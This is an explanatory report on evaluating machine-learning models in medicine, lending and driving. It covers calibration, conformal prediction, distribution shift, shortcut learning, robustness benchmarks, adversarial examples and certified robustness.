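3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n cases and a tolerated error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
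4. For a new case, include every class whose score would be no higher than this one.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. For example, if the model looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and assigns 70% to a harmless mole, 25% to melanoma and 5% to anything else, the set is "mole or melanoma". For a numerical prediction, the score can be the size of the error, and the method gives an interval around the prediction instead of a set.

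If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the true class. The 90% holds for any model, but a poor model's sets are so large that they are of little use.

The 90% coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the truth) is also an average over possible calibration sets. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, coverage with 99 calibration cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

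The guarantee assumes exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Cases from a new hospital or a later year can break this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose predictions are right for none of the patients under 25, but right often enough for older patients that the overall rate is still 95%.

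Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Earlier work had shown that no method can provide this without further assumptions about the data and still be useful, because its intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. They proved that no method can achieve this in a way that is essentially better than giving everyone much wider intervals with 99.5% coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats these limits as fundamental.

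A developer can get a guarantee for a few groups named in advance by calibrating each one separately, if there are enough cases. Coverage can be near its target overall but far below it for one group. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths in intensive care using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. With one model, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, close to the target of 90%, but they included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have given about the same overall coverage.

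When You and colleagues calibrated by outcome and level of risk, the prediction sets included death for 90.8% of those who died. But for 63.7% of all patients, the sets included both death and survival, which gives a doctor no useful information. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, conclude that conformal prediction has little practical value when there are only two classes. This is a serious limit in medicine and lending, where many decisions involve only two classes. It matters less for predicting the path of a car or a pedestrian, where the width of an interval is informative.

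### Passing the case to a person

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person. Evaluators draw a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. For prediction sets, "coverage" instead means how often the set contains the true answer.

Calibration matters when deciding which cases a model should pass to a human. In the example of 200 people from the start of this section, the original model is 90% confident about everyone, so its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to pass on. After Platt scaling, it is 70% confident about the first group and 90% confident about the second. If it then answers only for the second group and passes the other half of the cases to a human, the error rate on the cases it answers falls from 20%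 to 10%.

Some developers use conformal sets for this purpose and accept the answer whenever the set contains a single class. Mehrtens and colleagues call that a mistake, since the guarantee covers all sets together but not single-class sets on their own. They prefer to choose a confidence threshold on calibration data so that accuracy among the answered cases reaches a target with high probability. This guarantee is closer to what a hospital needs, though it also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases.

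In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2021) aim for no errors. They add an extra output to a finished network and train it on the cases the network got wrong, so that it signals when to reject a case. They report a 0% error rate on the cases answered, with around 10% rejected. But if a model makes no errors in 1,000 answers, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

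A low referral rate can also be misleading. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that uses conformal sets to sort lung cancer patients by their risk of dying within two years. It releases a patient without review if the set contains only "survives", flags the patient if it contains only "dies", and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. At first, the system referred every patient. After the researchers recalibrated the model so that its average estimate matched the death rate among local patients, it referred only 42.5%. Overall coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

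These results did not break the guarantee. A 90% target allows errors for 10% of patients, and about 23% of the patients died, so the sets could miss 44% of the deaths and still meet the target if every error fell on those who died. Separate thresholds for the two outcomes cut the wrongful releases to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. The percentages are rough because there were only 123 patients, 28 of whom died, and recalibration had no such effect on a second model. Still, the case is a good reason to check how many true events any such system releases without review.

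### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a truck as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detectors, give each input a score and reject it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

Two measures are standard. AUROC here is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. *AOE* (2026) reports both for the confidence method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 95%. For unfamiliar images that looked much like the familiar ones, AUROC was 88%, but FPR95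 was 48%.

The measures also depend on what counts as unfamiliar. *COOkeD* (2025) separates new classes from familiar classes whose appearance has changed, for example through lighting. Detectors should reject only the new classes, since a good classifier ought to recognize a dog in poor light. Existing detectors did poorly at making this distinction in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Their AUROCs ranged from about 50% (chance) to 69%, and they let through 79% to 98% of the new classes. The paper's own method reached an AUROC of 80% and let through 56%.

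Training on examples of unfamiliar images helps a detector find new classes. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that this training can make the classifier significantly worse at recognizing familiar classes under changed conditions. For a car's camera that would be a poor tradeoff, because rain and darkness are far more common than new kinds of object.

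### Uncertainty estimates under changed conditions

People need uncertainty estimates most when the model meets conditions that its developers did not test. Recent experiments suggest that in those conditions the estimates often become unreliable along with the predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model will behave when the data change.

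Roschewitz and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests of calibration under real changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and places, with 420 models and eight image tasks. Ensembles were better calibrated than single models, and so were models adapted from large pretrained ones. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the recalibration data helped single models, even for medical images. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

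Recalibrating a model only on the old data does little to correct its probabilities under new conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on satellite images, temperature scaling left one model's expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud unchanged at about 0.40. Ensembles helped only partly.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since a change in conditions breaks its central assumption. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested it alongside other methods on seven datasets. The conformal methods came close to their target coverage on all seven under the original conditions, but coverage fell slightly under mild changes and drastically under severe ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern from the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was near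 the 90% target on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive restored average coverage, but its prediction sets were much less informative.

Eniolade's kidney models gave the most extreme results, but they are also the weakest evidence. All five had a perfect AUROC on patients from the Indian hospital that supplied the data. On 97 patients in Boston, they ranked people about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58. Their conformal sets contained the truth for only 21–25% of these patients, and their ECEs were between 0.68 and 0.76. About 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, so an ECE of 0.76 means that the model gave almost everyone a probability near 100%. But seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India. No hospital should use a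 model that way, so although the test shows that probabilities can fail this badly, it isn't evidence that they usually do.

An average over many sites can hide such failures. If the sets cover 80% of patients at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the pooled coverage is exactly the 90% target. You and colleagues found that, for two of their three models, their method's gains were much larger over all hospitals together than within each hospital, and that this kind of cancellation accounted for most of the difference.

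The most reliable remedy is labeled data from the new setting. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumor detector on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on two others, where conformal coverage fell short of its target. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage to the target. But each new site would need its own labeled images, and a hospital that has them might do better to use them to improve the model itself.

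## Does performance hold when conditions change?

A test set from the same source as the training data can't show how well a model performs under new conditions, and it can overstate performance even under the old ones. If developers split a hospital's data by image instead of by patient, images from the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, cite a study of eye scans in which this mistake inflated accuracy by up to 30%, because neighboring slices of one scan look almost the same. They also cite a review that found leakage between training and test data in 294 papers.

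### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The inputs can change, or the prevalence of the event, or the relation between input and outcome:

| What changes | Driving | Credit | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Snow covers roads that the training images showed in summer | A lender starts advertising to students, who have short credit histories | A hospital opens a ward for very old patients |
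| Prevalence | A car moves from a suburb to a city with many more cyclists | A recession doubles the share of borrowers who default | Influenza season brings more pneumonia |
| Relation between input and outcome | Across a border, the same road marking means something else | During a government payment holiday, a missed payment no longer signals trouble | A new drug saves patients whose test results used to predict death |

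*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, uses the engineers' names for these changes: data drift, label drift and concept drift.

If only the inputs change, the right answer for any given input stays the same, but the model may have had too few similar examples to learn it. If only the prevalence changes, and ill people look the same as before, the model ranks patients as well as it did, but its probabilities are wrong. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct them by rescaling the odds. For example, an estimate of 50% at a hospital where 34.2% of X-rays show pneumonia becomes 2.3% at one where 1.2% do. If the relation between input and outcome changes, the developer needs new outcomes to learn the new relation.

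### Shortcuts

Those two pneumonia rates come from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), a study that made many researchers doubt test scores in medical imaging. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

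The pooled AUROC of 0.931 was misleading, because the AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Most of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and most of the other X-rays came from NIH. A model that recognized the hospital could usually rank a pneumonia case above another X-ray without using the lungs. A rule that ignored the images and gave every patient their hospital's pneumonia rate as a score had an AUROC of 0.861.

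Recognizing the hospital turned out to be easy. A second network identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai correctly, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. To find out whether this affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals:

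| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that the model relies on a feature that is associated with the outcome in the training data but not in general. It can also happen when a model is developed for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients' X-rays from those of emergency patients without error, and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had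 different rates of pneumonia.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a model that relies on a shortcut can fail when conditions change. The shape of an object determined its class, and in the training data its color matched the class 98% of the time. An ordinary model was about 99% accurate on such data, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the researchers reversed the relation between color and class. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate in both conditions, so a test on data like the training data would have favored the ordinary model.

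### Subgroups that nobody labeled

External validation can miss a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" already show a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports on a model whose AUROC for this condition was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated cases are the ones that can kill, but 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

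Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance. Labelling subtle fractures this way showed that a hip fracture model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A radiologist can also look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the drains were found. The third way is to have an algorithm cluster similar images and compare error rates between clusters. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But on a set of bone and joint X-rays, clustering did not separate the known subgroups.

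Searches for hidden weaknesses are still incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing recorded attributes, such as age and sex, can't reveal a weakness tied to something nobody recorded. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs miss subtle differences in how a scanner made the image. Clustering can miss them too, because it relies on the network's internal features, and training tends to make a network discard such differences.

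A difference in a model's performance between groups can also come from a factor that the dataset doesn't record. Earlier studies found that models that detect pneumothorax performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found no significant difference once the researchers balanced the data by the presence of chest drains.

### Equal on the test set, different in use

Bad data are not always to blame when a model fails in new conditions, because models trained in the same way on the same data can have different faults. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged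 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found that two copies of a model for diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Among ten copies of a skin disease model, accuracy varied more for one skin type than chance would easily explain, though the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

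External validation is evidence only about the version of the model that the evaluators tested. A retrained model needs its own tests, even if the developer used the same data.

### Measuring the loss

The most direct measure is the drop in performance under external validation. The pneumonia model's AUROC fell by 0.116, from 0.931 to 0.815. Products already in use can show such drops too, as the Epic sepsis model did in American hospitals. But the score can also rise without the model being any better if the new site has patients who are easier to classify or more careful labels.

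Evaluators can also create the new conditions themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection. Each corruption has five levels of severity. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, compares a model with AlexNet, an older network. If E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates in increasing fog and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, then:

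corruption error for fog = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures only how much the corruptions increase the error rate. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of clean images and, on average, 60% of foggy ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 45% and 80%. The model's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 45) = 114%, which is worse than AlexNet's 100%. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern, with a mean corruption error of 76.7% and a relative one of 105%.

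Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often a model changes its answer between nearly identical frames, which matters for a car's camera. When they gradually changed the scale of the image, a smaller ResNet changed its answer between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. These corruptions are all accidental, and an attacker who chooses how to alter the image can cause more errors with a smaller change.

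Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the true class and a misleading attribute, such as "pneumothorax, no drain". A common test is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures where water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% after ordinary training, 80.8% with Kumar's method, which uses no group labels, and 85.8% after training with the true group labels.

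Accuracy averaged over groups is unreliable when some groups are tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two examples in each minority group, and this accuracy was much higher on the validation data than on the final test data. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of getting both examples right, so a developer who tries many versions will soon find one that does so by chance.

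A developer can measure stability over time by training a model on data up to a certain date and reporting its performance for each later year separately. If AUROC is 0.80 in the first year, 0.78 in the second and 0.70 in the third, a reader who sees only the average of 0.76 will miss the decline.

### Current models

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called image classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images. That is no longer true of today's best models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models are now trained on huge collections of web images, which already include fog, blur and compression. A good score on ImageNet-C, the 2019 benchmark, may therefore show only that a model was trained on similar corruptions. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models and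 19 people. The best models matched the best person on three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three.

Many models still had serious weaknesses. One large model was right about 99.8% of undistorted photographs but only 24.6% of those covered with stickers. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images, so a driver's sense of which scenes are difficult is a poor guide to where a car's camera system will fail.

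A carmaker needs a model that works in fog, whether or not fog is new to the model. Novelty matters for conditions that nobody thought to include. Even familiar changes can reduce accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn images into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Ordinary edits, such as compression or a change in brightness, altered these numbers and lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used them.

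Newer medical models also perform poorly on some subgroups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, including some adapted for medicine, and found that average accuracy hid failures on particular diagnoses. The researchers gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses so that differences in illness would not be mistaken for differences in how the models treat people. They repeated the main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because many public X-ray labels come from written reports.

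### Is robustness just accuracy under another name?

A more accurate model usually does better on damaged images too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy under ordinary conditions and accuracy under changed conditions, across many models and several kinds of data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images, so developers cannot always rely on choosing the most accurate model. The correlation also describes models whose accuracy differs widely. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies were almost equally accurate, and their ordinary accuracy was of little use for choosing the most robust one.

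*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tries to separate the two properties with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

If models that score 80% on an ordinary test typically score 60% on the shifted data, one of them that scores 66% has an effective robustness of six percentage points. The result depends on the choice of ordinary test. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images and their captions, seemed unusually robust when researchers used ImageNet as the only ordinary test. Its advantage shrank when Shi, Carlini and colleagues added test sets that resembled each model's own training data (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, 2023).

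Another approach ignores whether predictions are correct. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* argues that baseline accuracy distorts most robustness measures, so it uses the share of predictions that stay the same after the evaluator adds random noise. This share doesn't depend on accuracy, but a model that gives every input the same answer gets a perfect score.

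The objection is right about research claims. Someone who says that a new training method makes models more robust should show a gain beyond what higher accuracy would bring. The objection matters much less to a buyer. In the fog example, AlexNet deteriorates less than the newer model, but it misclassifies about 80% of foggy images, compared with 60% for the newer model. A carmaker choosing between them should prefer the newer model, but it would be better to use neither.

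### Shuffling the labels

All these measures need data from changed conditions, and a laboratory with a new diagnostic method may have only one dataset. It may contain thousands of images that come from just ten patients or bacterial strains. In January 2026, Wadduwage and colleagues proposed a test for this situation:

1. Train and test a model with the true labels and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the strains. All images of one strain still share a label, but the label no longer means anything.
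3. Train a new model with the shuffled labels and test it against them.
4. Repeat this for every possible shuffle, or for a large sample. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which accuracy is at least as high as with the true labels.

A model that has learned something resistant strains have in common should do worse when the labels are shuffled. If it does just as well, it has probably learned to recognize each strain and remember its label. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a small network separated 0–4 from 5–9 with 98.5% accuracy, but the p-value was 0.91 because the network could learn almost any other division of the ten digits just as well. Rotating the digits 0–4 by 45 degrees gave them something in common, and the p-value fell to 0.008.

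Tests on real bacteria gave mixed results:

| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible strains, from microscope images | 72% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Two species, from microscope images | 77% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Which of two antibiotics suits the strain, from scattered laser light | 80% | 0.015 | 0.0002 |
| Resistant or susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus*, from scattered laser light | 80% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

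The last two models are equally accurate, but only the first of them clearly outperformed models trained on shuffled labels. Wadduwage and colleagues conclude that the laser data contain no sign of resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*. That conclusion is too strong, because there were only five strains and ten ways to label them, so even a perfect model could not have achieved a p-value below 0.10.

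The test can expose a model that memorizes strains, but a model can still get a low p-value by relying on a shortcut that correlates with the true labels, as chest drains do. In another demonstration, the researchers tinted pictures of some kinds of clothing red, and the p-value fell to 0.008. If a laboratory had photographed all its resistant strains under a redder lamp, its model would pass in the same way.

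### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, its operator can check its predictions against what happened, but often only after a long wait. A lender may wait a year or more to see who defaults, although an engineer can label yesterday's road images today. According to Naveed and colleagues, engineers watch for changes in the model's inputs and predictions while they wait. Banks often summarize such changes with a figure called the population stability index.

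Monitoring a model's inputs and scores quickly catches missing values, wrong formats and unfamiliar inputs, but it is much less useful for judging whether the predictions are right. If a hospital's model suddenly flags twice as many patients for pneumonia, the cause may be influenza or a new scanner. A lender's advertising campaign can change the mix of applicants without making the model worse. During a payment holiday, applications and scores may look the same even though a missed payment now means something different.

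Some methods estimate accuracy without knowing any outcomes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that two networks differing only in their random seeds agree on a share of familiar cases roughly equal to their accuracy. Under many shifts, agreement and accuracy fall together, so an engineer can estimate the new accuracy from the new level of agreement. But *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of this kind fail for subgroups created by strong misleading correlations. Two models that both use chest drains as a sign of illness will wrongly agree that a sick but untreated patient is healthy.

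A more dependable approach is to check a sample of the model's predictions early. A hospital could have a radiologist read 200 randomly chosen scans each month, whatever the model predicted. If the model were right about 90% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. But if 1% of patients were ill, the sample would include only about two of them, so the hospital would need a much larger sample to find out whether the model had begun to miss illnesses.

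## What can an attacker do to a model or learn from it?

An attacker looks for the change to a model's inputs that does the most damage, whereas fog and new scanners change them by accident. Attackers can also study a finished model to find out whose records are in its training data. Evaluators measure both risks by attacking the model themselves, and other methods can prove a limit on what an attacker could achieve in each case.

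### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a model that classified it correctly now gets it wrong. The limit specifies how the change is measured and how large it can be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both in the definition and notes that none of the usual measures matches human perception perfectly. One common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Another sets a maximum Euclidean length for the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

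Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and labels the image "dog" if the total is above zero. If every number changes by 8 steps in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that all the effects add up, which moves the total by 0.96. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the image they behave enough like this model for the same attack to work.

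### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly under every change the attacker is permitted to make. Evaluators canntry every change, so they run attack algorithms and count the cases the model still classifies correctly, which gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 30 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a second attack succeeds on 12 of the remaining 60 images, the figure drops to 48%, and a third attack might lower it again.

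According to Cohen and colleagues, many proposed defenses seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. Some only disrupted the calculation that attacks use to decide how to change each pixel. Adversarial training, which teaches the model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training, held up better.

Researchers responded with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no tuning, and with RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses the suite to test models. A fixed suite makes results comparable, but a defense may resist only those four attacks. RobustBench therefore restricts which kinds of defense can enter and invites researchers to submit better attacks, including ones designed for a particular model.

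Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary classifiers. These are the best AutoAttack results in that comparison:

| Test images | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
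| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the most robust model loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy when images are changed in ways people would barely notice. It is also 12 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. Some of that 12-point gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) had already described progress there as having plateaued.

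### Proving a lower bound

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the image and add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
2. Have the model classify every copy, and answer with the most common class.
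3. From the counts, calculate a cautious low estimate of the top class's share, pA, and a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, pB.
4. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For pA = 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for pB = 0.01 it gives −2.33. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. An attacker limited to a change of that size could alter one pixel value by 148 steps, or 1,000 of them by fewer than five steps each.

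The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a change of length d can reduce the top class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) but no lower. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could reduce it from 99% to 63%, still a majority. At length 0.58, it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone.

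More noise increases the radius if the shares stay the same, but it also hides the object in the picture, so the shares usually fall. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, pA can be no higher than about 0.9993 at that level of confidence, so the radius certified with a σ of 0.25 can't exceed 0.80. Certifying one small CIFAR-10 image took about 14 seconds on a single graphics card, which is too slow to certify every frame while a car is moving.

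Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Sun and colleagues tested the same approach with noise of σ = 0.5 and measured certified accuracies of 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0.

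On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's data is 87.3%, while the best certified accuracy among the standard smoothed models that Sun and colleagues tested is 57.0%. These figures come from different models, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on one model's robust accuracy. But a buyer who wants proof of robustness currently has to accept a much lower figure than one for whom it is enough that known attacks failed.

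Other methods avoid the random sampling. If a developer builds a network whose score can't change by more than K for each unit of change in the input, and an input scores s above the decision boundary, no change smaller than s/K can push the score across it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to networks with over a billion parameters. Its certificates are certain rather than highly probable, but networks of this kind have long performed poorly on large image collections.

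### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that the model's answer would stay the same, but that answer may still be wrong. A model that calls every image a dog would get a certificate for every image, because its answer never changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where evaluators know the true classes, but it can't be measured when the model is in use, because nobody knows them.

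The guarantee also covers only the kind of change that the proof is about. Rotating a picture or moving it sideways slightly alters many pixel values by a lot, so the result usually falls outside the certified radius, though a person would hardly notice the change. The certificate also doesn't protect against tampering with the training data. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may drop other precautions when a model is called "certified", and that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search. The same limits apply to the formal proofs covered by ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks.

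### From the model to the car

An attacker on a street can put a printed pattern where a car's camera will see it, but can't set the camera's pixel values directly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks that use such patterns to hide traffic signs from four commercial car models from leading brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

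One reason for the low rate is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, and an attack hides it 90% of the time, independently at each chance. To keep the sign hidden, the attack has to succeed all 20 times, which happens only 12% of the time. Memory makes fake signs more effective. If the car detects a fake sign only 10% of the time, it still has an 88% chance of detecting it at least once in 20 chances. The success rate on single images can therefore greatly overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of fake ones.

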